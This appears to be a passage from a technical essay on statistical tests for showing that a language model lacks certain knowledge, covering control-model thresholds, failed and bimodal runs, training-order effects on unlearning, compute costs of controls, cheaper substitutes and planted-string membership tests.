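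If x is the tested model's score, the one-sided 95% upper limit on how far exposure raised it is

(x − x̄) + t_{n−1, 0.95} × s × √(1 + 1/n)

and the tester may claim absence within the margin only if this limit is below it. In the worked example, suppose that a tested model scores 35.0%. With three controls and the assumed spread of 1.6 points, exposure could have added up to 6.1 points. With five controls the limit is 4.4 points, about half the effect of full exposure, and with ten it is 3.8. Unlimited controls would still leave 3.3, because the tested model is a single run with its own luck. If the tester had chosen a margin of three points, the model would be below the threshold in every case, but the claim of absence would fail in every case too. The correct verdict would be "inconclusive".

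Researchers in other fields report a similar interval for a single case. *A statistical method for single sample analysis of HumanMethylation450 array data*, a paper on genetic testing of individual patients, gives the example of a patient who is one standard deviation below the average of ten controls. The 95% interval for the true distance runs from 0.2 to 1.75 standard deviations below the average. With three controls, it would run from 2.4 below to 0.5 above. This interval estimates where the patient falls among healthy people. The limit on the effect of exposure is wider because it also allows for how the tested model would have scored without exposure.

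Studies of unlearning have started to use equivalence tests, usually in a two-sided form that checks whether a difference lies between −Δ and +Δ. Habbati and colleagues fixed a margin of 5 percentage points in advance, mainly because recovery varied by 3 to 4 points between seeds. On CIFAR-10, their unlearning variants were equivalent within that margin. On CIFAR-100, three of the four comparisons based on recovery from five images showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence, although the gaps were under two points. The researchers estimate that a conclusive result would have required about 40 classes instead of ten.

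A margin based on noise is reasonable for comparing methods but risky for an absence test, because it grows with the noise. A developer with very variable models could claim that knowledge is absent while much of it remains. It is better to use graded exposure to base the margin on a dose that would matter.

Failing an equivalence test does not show a difference either. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models before and after unlearning with a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper describes equivalence as "rejected" for all its scores, but one Dutch style score failed the test after moving only from 1.0 to 0.979, which is within the margin. The data for that score were too weak to decide. Overlapping error bars do not establish equivalence, as *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*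 (2026) notes about its own results.

A margin can also be too strict for any model to meet. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) allowed a small tolerance when comparing whole output distributions, but its test still flagged models retrained from scratch without the deleted data when the only change was a different batch size or half as many training steps. A tester can check for this problem by holding out a control model that never saw the data and testing whether it meets the margin.

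A limit in percentage points is hard to interpret when deciding whether to release a model, but Shilov and colleagues show how to convert a score into an amount of training data. They trained small language models on English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and plotted prediction loss on Spanish text against the number of Spanish tokens. They then took a model that had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but whose training method confined Spanish to a removable set of weights. After they removed those weights, the model's loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. They converted the measured loss, but a tester could convert the upper limit in the same way. The tester could then claim that the model shows no more knowledge than one trained on a stated number of tokens about the subject, and a developer could compare that number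 with how much the filter is likely to have missed.

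## Outlier runs, clustered scores and mismatched controls

The thresholds and error rates so far assume that control scores form one group without outliers, that the controls match the tested model in everything except the target knowledge, and that they lack that knowledge. When one of these assumptions fails, training more controls often doesn't help.

### Failed runs

Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs in *PolyPythias*, seeds 3 and 4, had loss spikes and finished with poor accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues looked in the weights for earlier signs of trouble. For each checkpoint they computed 14 statistics, such as the average size of the weights and the spread of the singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics to assign each checkpoint to one of five states.

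Healthy runs passed through states 0 to 4 in order. The two failed runs entered state 2 too early and never reached state 3, where the weights of healthy runs become smaller and less spread out. The failed runs jumped from state 2 to state 4 as the spread of the singular values rose, then fell back to state 0 and performed worse as that spread collapsed.

The weights started to look unusual long before the benchmark scores fell, but the researchers could predict final performance reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. Stopping a bad run at that point would save only about a sixth of its compute.

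They identified failed runs by flagging any run whose accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. One bad run can inflate the standard deviation enough that this rule misses another. Averaged over four tasks, seed 4 is 2.80 standard deviations below the mean and seed 3 only 0.57 below. (The paper labels these numbers as regression coefficients, but they add up to zero and have the right variance, so they are almost certainly fitted scores.) Applied to these averages, the rule would flag only seed 4. When the calculation is repeated without seed 4, seed 3 is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the new mean. With five or fewer controls, the rule can't flag any run, because no score in so small a group can be more than two standard deviations from the group's mean.

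Keeping failed runs can make a test useless. Suppose eight normal controls average 34.3% on the 868 cleaned biology questions, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points as in the earlier worked example, and two failed controls score 25%, the score expected from guessing.

| Controls used | Average | Standard deviation | 5% threshold | 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight normal runs | 34.3% | 1.6 | 37.5% | 39.4% |
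| All ten runs | 32.4% | 4.2 | 40.5% | 44.8% |

These are prediction bounds. With the failed runs included, the 1% threshold is above the unfiltered model's score of 43.2%, so a fully exposed model would pass as lacking the knowledge.

Low control scores don't affect the rank rule, but one odd high score can make the threshold too high. On the full benchmark, a control that ended up always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, and that would become the threshold.

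### Exclusion rules

A tester should keep failed runs among the controls if the tested model could equally well have been a failed run, and the rank rule's guarantee holds with them included. But developers usually discard a run that has gone wrong, so the tested model has already been through a selection, and the controls need to go through the same one.

The reverse mistake is to drop failed controls but keep a tested model that would have failed the same rule. A model with damaged general abilities may score low on everything, including subjects it has learned about, so it would too easily pass a test for lacking knowledge. Such a model should be reported as unsuitable for the test.

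An exclusion rule is safe if it treats the tested model and the controls alike, because if the models were exchangeable before exclusion, the ones that remain are exchangeable too. A rule such as "drop any run whose training loss rises by more than a set amount" meets this condition because it uses only each run's own record. A rule based on distance from the group's average meets it only if that average includes the tested model.

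*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering researchers, recommends writing down exclusion criteria before running anything and never excluding a run because of the result being measured. It also recommends reporting how many runs were dropped and, if dropping them makes a real difference, giving the result with and without them. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* omitted three checkpoints because their files were missing, which had nothing to do with how those models behaved. It also left seeds 3 and 4 out of its main figure because their predictions were unusual. The paper reports this openly, and it was reasonable for a figure about typical models, but a tester setting a threshold could not exclude runs for that reason.

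Dropping a control because it scores suspiciously high raises the false-positive rate. With 19 controls, using the second-highest score as the threshold instead of the highest raises the rate from 5% to 10%, because a never-exposed model then only has to rank in the top two of 20. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured the same effect in image data. In one set of experiments, 5% of the reference cases were outliers, and the target false-positive rate was 1%. Removing the highest-scoring 5% of references raised the actual rate to 3.6%, because many of the removed cases were ordinary.

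In *No Safe Dose*, keeping or dropping one low-scoring control determined whether all five exposed models passed or failed, so anyone who decides this after seeing the scores is also deciding the result.

Excluding runs also leaves fewer controls. If one run in 25 fails, as in *PolyPythias* overall, a set of 19 has a 54% chance of including at least one failure. Training 21 runs gives a 95% chance that at least 19 will be usable.

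### Scores that form two groups

Sometimes a skill appears in some seeds and not in others, and there is no failed run to remove. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that this explains many of the sudden jumps in ability that researchers see as models grow. Near the size at which a skill becomes learnable, a model either learns it or doesn't, and larger models are more likely to learn it. A researcher who trains only one model per size sees a jump instead of this rising probability.

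The paper's clearest evidence comes from very small models trained from scratch, with 200 seeds per size on an addition task and 250 on a counting task. The models had to solve longer problems than any in their training data. At many sizes, the scores formed a high group and a low group. The share of successful runs mostly grew gradually with size, while the most common score jumped.

Training full-sized language models from many seeds would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, and randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near 0% because they didn't produce valid answers. With 10%, the runs split into one group near 0% and another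 at 25% or higher. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above guessing level.

The split at 10% also appeared in the prediction loss on the answers, so it was not an artefact of counting answers as right or wrong. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from having a single peak, gave p < 0.001 for that loss. But the loss on the training text had a single smooth peak, so a tester who checked only the training loss would see 80 runs that looked normal and no sign of two groups.

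Scores split even more sharply in a grammar experiment. The researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. On test sentences that distinguished the two rules, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer models formed a single group around 70%.

The MMLU result is weaker evidence about pretraining, because all 80 runs shared most of their initial weights. The runs also differed more in whether they answered in the right format than in what they knew. But format often causes trouble in absence tests. One 13-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier learned the letter format quite suddenly during pretraining, so controls that finish training near such a point could easily split.

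A mean and standard deviation are a poor summary of scores that fall into two groups. Suppose that never-exposed models score about 25% if they haven't learned the format and 35% if they have. Three controls from the lower group with a standard deviation of one point give a 5% prediction bound of 28.4%, and any never-exposed model from the upper group will fail. If one of the three controls had come from the upper group instead, the bound would be about 48%, and almost any model would pass.

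If only one never-exposed model in ten belongs to the upper group, three controls will all come from the lower group 73% of the time. If the gap between the groups is also large compared with the spread within them, the false-positive rate is at least about 7%, even with a nominal 1% threshold. Ten controls reduce this to about 3.5%. The rank rule's guarantee still holds when the scores split into two groups.

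Removing the split is better than modeling it. Training every model briefly on the answer format, or using cloze questions, should put most models in the same group. The tester should also plot the individual scores, although a small set of controls can miss a second group. If a quarter of runs belong to the smaller group, three controls will include both groups only 56% of the time, compared with 94% for ten controls.

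Exposed models can also split into two groups, with only some runs learning the skill. When this happens, a single exposed model may fail to trigger the test because the test is weak or because that run never learned the material. Researchers need several exposed runs to tell which.

### Controls of a different size or recipe

In the MMLU experiment, the 10% mixture split the 0.5-billion-parameter runs but not the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, which all scored around or above guessing level. The distribution of scores can therefore have a different shape in small controls than in the larger model they stand in for.

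The effect of filtering also changes with model size. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that removing medical text set the larger models back more, relative to unfiltered models of the same size. They tried testing models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters with medical exams, but even the unfiltered ones scored too low to show whether filtering had worked. Control models and exposed models of that size would both score near chance on such exams.

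The text that replaces deleted documents can also matter. O'Brien and colleagues matched the number of training tokens. To keep the share of scientific text similar, they also replaced deleted documents in the weak filter's annealing data with others that the blocklist had flagged but a classifier had approved. The model trained with this data scored 54.05% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, while the strong-filter model scored 47.29%. LAMBADA doesn't test virology, so the two recipes may differ in more than the target knowledge, but with one run of each, the gap could also be chance.

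A small mismatch between the controls and the tested model can greatly increase the false-positive rate. Suppose a tester has unlimited controls and sets the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, but models like the tested one would average one standard deviation above the controls even without the target knowledge. The real rate is then 26%. In *Deep Ignorance*, practice with multiple-choice questions added about two points, which would raise the rate to about 35% if the standard deviation were 1.6 points. More controls would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average. If the controls have the advantage instead, the threshold is too high and the test can miss real knowledge.

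### The order of training

Even controls trained on exactly the right data can differ from the tested model if the data came in a different order. This matters most for models that have undergone unlearning. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages: instruction following, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics and refusal of unsafe requests. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last, and kept the other three in the same order. They then made each model unlearn the refusals using the same procedure.

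The results depended heavily on the order of the stages. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to make the unwanted answers less likely. With this method, the average log-probability of a refusal in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell by 14.9 when the refusal stage came first and by 2.9 when it came last. The accompanying change in mathematics accuracy differed between orders by 24 percentage points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama model and by 28 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

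Unlearning was usually slowest when the refusals came last. Yu and colleagues describe one exception, but their table seems to show two among the 15 combinations of model and method. The table gives one value for each combination and order, so some individual differences may be ordinary variation between runs. Such variation is unlikely to explain the slower unlearning of recent material, because that pattern is so consistent.

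The training order also affected whether unlearning extended beyond the targeted wording. The researchers taught a 3-billion-parameter model two wordings of each unsafe answer, along with a refusal, in six different orders, and then made it unlearn one wording. In four of the orders, only that wording became less likely, but in the other two, the alternative wording did too. Testing only the unlearned wording could therefore make the knowledge seem missing when the model could still express it in other words.

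Yu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression. If two models see the same data in opposite orders, their weights start unlearning with a difference Δθ₀. After t steps of gradient ascent on the data to be forgotten, the difference is

Δθ_t = (I + M)ᵗ Δθ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

where X contains the k examples to be forgotten and η is the step size. Each step multiplies the part of the difference that lies along those examples by more than one, so the models' predictions eventually move apart exponentially. They can't both end up matching the same model retrained without the examples.

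The proof covers only gradient ascent in linear models, and the experiments cover only methods that use just the data to be forgotten. Methods that also train on the data to be kept might do better. For an absence test, it is safest to train the controls in the same stages and order as the tested model, leaving out only the target knowledge. Exposed models should receive the target material at the stage where the tested model would have been trained on it.

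### Controls that know something

A tester can match everything else and still have controls that contain some of the target knowledge. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught nearly all the labelled test documents, but those were mostly scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the same knowledge could appear in lectures, news articles or exam questions. They added machine-rewritten papers in those styles and some labelled web pages. This helps, but machine-written lectures may be easier to catch than real ones. Their filter also let through any document with only one blocklisted term.

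Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering whole documents leaves a good deal of medical material in the training data. Their 1.8-billion-parameter model with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. When they removed individual medical tokens instead, the model did only about as well as an unfiltered one trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. General English and biology also help a model predict medical text, so neither figure measures only leaked knowledge. A model can also infer some facts from related material, which a filter can prevent only by deleting that material too.

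If only a few controls have the knowledge, the test becomes too lenient. Bashari and colleagues give a limit for the false-positive rate of the rank-based test when n₀ reference cases are clean and n₁ are not:

rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − E[F₁(Q)])

Here α is the intended false-positive rate, Q is the threshold, and F₁(Q) is the share of contaminated cases that score no higher than Q. If a tester uses the second-highest of 39 control scores as a 5% threshold, and one control has learned the target knowledge and outscores the rest, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 2.6%. The rate falls because the contaminated control raises the threshold, which also makes real knowledge less likely to exceed it. In the paper's image experiments, with 5% contamination and a target rate of 1%, the actual false-positive rate was 0.4%, and clean references would have caught almost twice as many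 real outliers.

An outlier distorts the prediction bound more. If one of ten controls in the biology example had full exposure and scored 43.2%, while the other nine averaged 34.3% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the 1% threshold would rise to 44.6%, high enough for the model trained on unfiltered data to pass.

Bashari and colleagues suggest inspecting the highest-scoring references and removing only the confirmed outliers. A tester could similarly search the training data of the highest-scoring controls for missed documents. But their guarantee is weak for small sets. With 19 clean controls and a 5% target, the tester can inspect only one control, and the guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate is about 10%.

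A leaky filter will probably affect every control, because they all train on the same filtered data. If the tested model also trained on that data, the test can't detect the leak. The tested model and the controls are then exchangeable, so the tested model will pass about 95% of the time at a 5% threshold, however much the filter missed. Such a test can show only that the model has no more knowledge than the filter usually lets through.

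The controls therefore need a stricter filter than the tested model. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can filter effectively if the developer sets it to remove more text and has enough compute for pretraining. But a stricter filter also removes more harmless text, which makes the controls less like the tested model in other ways. It is probably better to accept some of that mismatch and measure it on subjects unrelated to the target knowledge than to use controls that share the leak.

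A test on which the expected score from guessing is known provides a separate check. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored around guessing level in the cloze format, which makes large leaks unlikely. But with 1,076 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a leak that raised the score by a point or two could go unnoticed.

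## What control models cost and what cheaper substitutes measure

Each additional control costs about as much to pretrain as the tested model did, so a tester who wants 19 controls for one model has to pay for 20 pretraining runs. That is affordable for a small model but not for most large ones, so many testers will have to rely on cheaper substitutes.

### The price of full controls

The best-documented price comes from O'Brien and colleagues. One of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 15,632 hours of computing on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, or five days on a cluster of 128. They worked this out from the amount of arithmetic in a run and the average speed of their chips:

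3.14 × 10²² operations ÷ 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 5.63 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 15,600 hours

At that rate, the 19 controls that the rank rule needs for a 5% false-positive rate would take about 297,000 GPU-hours. The 59 controls needed for a 5% tolerance bound would take 922,000 GPU-hours, and the 99 that the rank rule needs for a 1% false-positive rate would take 1.55 million. The same cluster would need 97 days for 19 controls and more than 16 months for 99.

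Rental prices vary, but at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the three sets would cost about $594,000, $1.8 million and $3.1 million. At that price, the project's $476,000 pretraining contract would pay for 238,000 GPU-hours, or 15 complete runs. A developer with the same budget could train ten controls and five exposed models, which would be enough for a fairly sensitive prediction bound but not for the rank rule at 5%.

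Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models, each using about as many GPU-hours as one of O'Brien and colleagues' models. Each run took 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds on 256 A100s, an older and slower chip. That is about 15,300 GPU-hours per run and 153,000 for all ten. Each model trained on 210 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for O'Brien and colleagues' models.

Current models of this size often train on far more text, which increases the compute required as much as adding parameters does. *Signal and Noise* gives the compute for OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 7-billion-parameter version trained on 4 trillion tokens and took 1.6 × 10²³ operations. The 32-billion-parameter version trained on 6 trillion tokens and took 1.2 × 10²⁴. The table converts these figures to H100-hours, assuming the same efficiency as in O'Brien and colleagues'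 runs. The first row is the average for the twenty 1-billion-parameter models trained for *Signal and Noise*.

| Model | Training tokens | H100-hours per run | 19 controls | 99 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | about 100 billion | 1,150 | 22,000 | 114,000 |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 550 billion | 15,632 | 297,000 | 1.55 million |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 4 trillion | 110,000 | 2.1 million | 10.9 million |
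| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 6 trillion | 830,000 | 15.7 million | 82 million |

At $2 an hour, 19 controls for the largest of these models would cost about $31 million. Leading commercial models probably need much more compute, so a full set of controls for one of them isn't realistic.

Filtering the data for the controls adds less compute than training them, because they can all share one filtered dataset. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtering took under 1% of the arithmetic in one training run. It still occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the GPU-hours for a training run.

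Testing a control takes far less compute than training one. One of their fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, and those 34 GPU-hours are about 0.2% of the hours used for pretraining. If the intraclass correlation were 0.8, the best number of repeats per control would be 11, which would add only 2.4% to the pretraining hours. Testing takes much more compute when it covers many checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* used 23,000 H100-hours to train its twenty models and 94,000 to evaluate hundreds of models and thousands of intermediate checkpoints.

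### Borrowing the spread

A threshold depends on the average and the spread of the control scores. The average has to come from never-exposed models that closely resemble the tested one, but a few of them give a usable estimate. The spread is what three or five controls estimate so badly, and a tester may be able to get it more cheaply from other models. If the true standard deviation σ were known, the threshold with n controls would be

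x̄ + z × σ × √(1 + 1/n)

where z is 1.645 for a 5% false-positive rate and 2.326 for 1%. With three controls, this puts the threshold 1.90 or 2.69 standard deviations above the average, instead of 3.37 or 8.04. In the worked biology example, where the controls average 34.3% with a spread of 1.6 points, the 1% threshold from three controls would fall from 47.2% to 38.6%. The unfiltered model scored 43.2%, so the test would now catch it.

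The borrowed spread may be too small. If the real standard deviation is twice the borrowed one, a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of 21%, and a nominal 1% test has a rate of 12%. Adding more controls doesn't help, because it only improves the estimate of the average. A substitute's value therefore depends on which sources of variation it leaves out.

| Substitute for 19 full controls | Compute | What it leaves out |
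|---|---|---|
| 19 branches from one late checkpoint | 41,000 H100-hours | initial weights and most of the data order |
| 19 models with 1 billion parameters | 22,000 H100-hours | anything that changes with size |
| 19 fine-tuned copies of one 1-billion-parameter model | about three hours of training | all variation from pretraining |
| The last checkpoints of one control | one full run | all differences between runs |
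| Older public models | no training | seed variation cannot be separated from differences in design |
| Other test items in the tested model | no training | all differences between models |

### Fine-tuned copies of one base model

Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the invented facts in TOFU in about ten minutes, so training 99 such models would take less than 17 hours. These models are proper controls if the target knowledge could only have come from fine-tuning and the tested model started from the same base model.

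*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used repeated fine-tunes of one recipe as the baseline for comparing recipes. Their spread shows how large a difference can arise by chance, so a claimed improvement has to be larger than that. The comparison works because all the models share a base model.

If the tested model would have learned the knowledge in pretraining, copies of its own base can't serve as never-exposed controls. Copies of a base pretrained on filtered data can be used instead, but together they count as only one control.

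A tester who treated copies of one filtered base as independent would get far too many false positives. Suppose 80% of the variance in scores lies between pretraining runs, and the tester uses hundreds of these copies to set a threshold intended to give a 5% false positive rate. If the scores are normally distributed, a never-exposed model from another pretraining run would exceed the threshold 29% of the time. The threshold accounts for the spread among the copies, but not for the chance that their shared base has an unusually low score.

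### Branches from a late checkpoint

One compromise is to repeat only the end of pretraining, which in O'Brien and colleagues' design is the annealing stage. Each repeat takes about 1,400 H100-hours, one eleventh of the compute of a full run. Training the first stage once and branching 19 annealing runs from it would take 41,000 H100-hours, 86% less than 19 full runs.

The branches can differ in the order of the last 50 billion tokens, but they share their initial weights and all earlier training, so comparing them probably leaves out most of the variation between seeds. In the fifty runs of van der Wal and colleagues, agreement between seeds had already fallen to about its final level by step 10,000 of 143,000. Models therefore seem to diverge early, long before the branches start at 91% of training.

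The annealing stage may still affect biology scores out of proportion to its length. Academic sources made up 30% of its tokens, and the researchers chose a mixture with more science than usual to raise the baseline model's WMDP-Bio score. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the variation between runs comes from annealing.

A developer could find out by combining both kinds of repeat. Five separate first stages with four branches each would take about 99,500 H100-hours, only 27% more than five ordinary controls. The developer would get five independent pretraining runs and a first estimate of how much variation the last stage adds. If branches from one checkpoint differed nearly as much as the separate runs did, later tests could rely on branches with more confidence.

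Branches are also proper controls if the target knowledge could only have entered in the last stage. For example, a developer whose web text contains nothing on the subject might want to know whether the model learned it from the scientific papers in the annealing data. The tested model and the controls would all continue from the same checkpoint, so their shared history would not bias the comparison.

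### Successive checkpoints of one run

Scores also move up and down between the last checkpoints of a single run, and measuring this requires no additional training. In *Signal and Noise*, the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ARC-Challenge varied over a range of 1.7% within the final 30 checkpoints. The researchers define noise as the standard deviation of the last n checkpoint scores m_i divided by their mean:

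noise = √( Σ (m_i − m̄)² / (n − 1) ) / m̄

They propose this as an alternative to measuring variation between seeds that takes less compute, because the two kinds of noise correlate across benchmarks (R² is 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order).

This shows that benchmarks with noisy checkpoints also tend to have noisy seeds, but not that the two kinds of noise are equally large. If seed noise were always three times checkpoint noise, R² would be 1, but a threshold based on checkpoint noise would be much too low. The researchers also averaged each run's last 20 checkpoints before comparing runs, which removes most of the checkpoint noise from their measure of seed noise. A score from a single final checkpoint contains both kinds of noise.

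A few checkpoints can also give a poor estimate of checkpoint noise itself. The researchers repeatedly drew five of the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and compared their standard deviation with that of all 30. Depending on the benchmark, the estimate was off by more than 20% in nearly half of the draws or more. On MMLU it was always off by more than 20%, and in 17% of draws it was at least twice the standard deviation of all 30. One outlier among the 30 checkpoints would produce almost exactly this pattern, because a random draw of five includes any given checkpoint one time in six, or about 17% of the time.

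Checkpoint noise is more useful for choosing a score than for setting a threshold. A tester can use it to drop an unstable benchmark or probe before training any controls. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints also removes some noise with almost no extra compute, provided that the tester does it for the tested model and all the controls. *Signal and Noise* reports that this averaging made small models' scores slightly better predictors of which of two datasets would produce the better large model. On the average of 30 tasks, the share of correct predictions rose from 68.9% to 71.3%.

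### Smaller models and shorter runs

Each 1-billion-parameter model in *Signal and Noise* took about a fourteenth of the compute of one of O'Brien and colleagues' models. Nineteen controls of that size would take less compute than one and a half full-size ones. Van der Wal and colleagues similarly traded model size for more seeds and more checkpoints, stopping at 410 million parameters because their compute was limited.

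They argue that small models reliably predict how representations in larger ones develop during training. That may be true of the general course of training, but a threshold depends on the score itself, which rises with model size. A small control will usually have less general knowledge to guess with, so its threshold will be too low for a larger model.

The spread is easier to carry over than the average, but it doesn't follow a simple rule either. *Signal and Noise* reports checkpoint noise for four sizes of OLMo 2, as a percentage of the mean score:

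| Benchmark | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

On the first three benchmarks, the noise falls from the smallest model to the next and then hardly changes. On MMLU it varies irregularly with model size, and the high value at 7 billion parameters is probably due to an unusual checkpoint. If variation between seeds behaves similarly, a 7-billion-parameter model could give a fair estimate of the spread between seeds at 32 billion on many scores. That is a big assumption, since all these figures come from single runs.

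Shorter training also saves compute. Madaan and colleagues found that the spread between seeds stayed fairly constant as scores rose during training, and they suggest that their estimates may hold for models trained for longer. In O'Brien and colleagues' design, stopping training after 210 billion tokens would cut the compute for a control by 62%. Like small models, shorter runs could help to estimate the spread but not the average. They also fail for skills that appear late in training, such as answering MMLU questions by letter.

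Small models are probably most useful for trying out the test before paying for large controls. For the price of one or two full-size runs, a tester can train a dozen or more small controls and a few small exposed models, then check whether the score separates them, whether the controls split into groups and how much the pretraining run matters. If the test can't distinguish exposed from never-exposed models, the tester has to decide whether the models are too small to learn the subject or the score is bad.

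### Models from before the facts existed

A model can't have learned about a virus that nobody had discovered when its developer published the weights. Older public models can therefore serve as unexposed controls for any fact that emerged after their release, without anyone having to train a new model.

The publication date of the weights is safer to use than the developer's reported training cutoff. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that a reported cutoff can be inaccurate. A developer may update a model without changing the official date, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some later material. A developer may also have collected some sources long before the cutoff, so the model may lack more recent material from them.

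When O'Brien and colleagues looked for shortcut questions in WMDP-Bio, they chose Llama 3.3 70B partly because its reported cutoff, December 2023, came before the benchmark's release in March 2024. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorised the questions. But the cutoff doesn't show whether the model knew the biology, most of which was presumably in print long before.

The main limit of using old models as controls is that most dangerous knowledge is not new, so no capable model predates it. Old models also differ from the tested model in size, design and data, not only in seed. They are usually weaker, and a newer model may work out a recent finding from general knowledge when an older one can't. A threshold from old models would then be too low. The spread among old models reflects the choices of several developers and could be much wider or narrower than the spread between seeds.

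### Comparing items inside one model

The substitute that takes the least compute is to train no other models and compare the tested model's behaviour on the target material with its behaviour on material that was certainly not in its training data. Zhang and colleagues explain why this comparison usually can't give a false-positive rate.

They are concerned with people who want to prove in court that a developer trained on their text. Suppose the developer has collected a dataset that includes a text x, and a coin flip decides whether x stays in. The null hypothesis is that the developer removed x before training the model f. If a test reports exposure whenever a statistic T(f, x) falls in some region S, its false-positive rate is

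FPR = Pr [ T(f, x) ∈ S ], with f trained without x

The text x is fixed, and the probability is over all the models that training without x could have produced. Never-exposed controls estimate this same probability. An outsider can't estimate it, because they don't have the developer's data or training procedure and couldn't afford to retrain a large model even with them.

Researchers have often instead estimated how often the test indicates exposure on other texts x′ that the same model never saw. Zhang and colleagues use a simple example to show that this estimate can differ greatly from the real false-positive rate. Suppose that models trained without x have a prediction loss on x of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. A test that indicates exposure when the loss is below 0.5 has a real false-positive rate of 50%, but the estimate from the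 other texts is 0%, however many of them the researcher tries.

A never-exposed model may also happen to guess well on one subject, such as virology, and badly on everything else it hasn't learned. Questions about other subjects would not reveal this, but a second pretraining run might.

The comparison texts may also differ from the target text in ways unrelated to training. Articles from after a model's cutoff mention new events and names, so they may be harder for the model to predict than older articles, even if it was trained on neither. Some researchers reduce this problem by using texts from just before and just after the cutoff. One study compared scientific papers from the month before OpenLLaMA's cutoff with papers from the month after. Zhang and colleagues object that this works only for texts from around the cutoff, and that the model may have been trained on neither group if the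 developer collected the scientific papers for training earlier.

Zhang and colleagues accept absence tests when researchers control the training data and can train models with and without the text, although their paper's title seems to rule the tests out altogether. A developer who trains proper controls meets both conditions. The paper's argument against these tests applies to outside testers and to any developer who can't afford the controls.

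### Planted strings

There is one case in which items inside a single model can replace control models completely. The tester draws a string at random from a large set 𝒳, plants it in text that the developer may collect, and keeps the other strings unused. After training, the tester ranks all the strings by how well the model predicts them. If the planted string is among the top k, the test reports that the model trained on it. The false-positive rate is at most

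k / |𝒳|

where |𝒳| is the number of strings in the set. For any model that never saw the planted string, no more than k strings can be in the top k. Since the tester chose the string at random and the choice had no effect on the model, the chance of having picked one of those k is at most k/|𝒳|. This holds for every possible model, so it holds whatever the developer's data, code or seed.

The argument is the same as for the rank rule, except that 99 unused strings replace the 99 control models. Ranking 100 short strings takes almost no compute. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. There are a billion such numbers, so if the true one ranks in the top thousand, the false-positive rate is at most one in a million.

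The guarantee holds even for an oddly behaved model. In the earlier example, the model had an even chance of predicting one particular text perfectly without having seen it. If that text is one of 100 strings, the tester has only a 1% chance of picking it. The false-positive rate is high for that string, but the average over the random choice is still at most k/|𝒳|.

The argument holds only if the choice is truly random and the planted string affects nothing else in the training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest planting meaningless text that web crawlers collect but people don't notice, such as a hidden line in a page's code. If readers copied the string to other sites, a model could learn it without seeing the original page.

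A low rank is weak evidence that the page was absent. The model may have seen the string too few times to remember it, or the developer may have removed it before training. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues inserted other texts in different numbers of copies. Doing the same with these strings would show how many copies the test needs, at least for that pretraining run.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other ways to show exposure without control models. In the first, the owner watermarks a text by using a random key to favour certain words throughout. The key plays the same role as the random string, and later tests look for traces of the favoured words in the model's output. In the second, the tester gets the model to reproduce a long passage from a short prompt. If there are |𝒰| plausible continuations, all about equally likely beforehand, and the tester tries |𝒫| prompts, the false-positive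 rate is at most roughly |𝒫|/|𝒰|. Nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly, but the number is very large for several sentences of distinctive prose.

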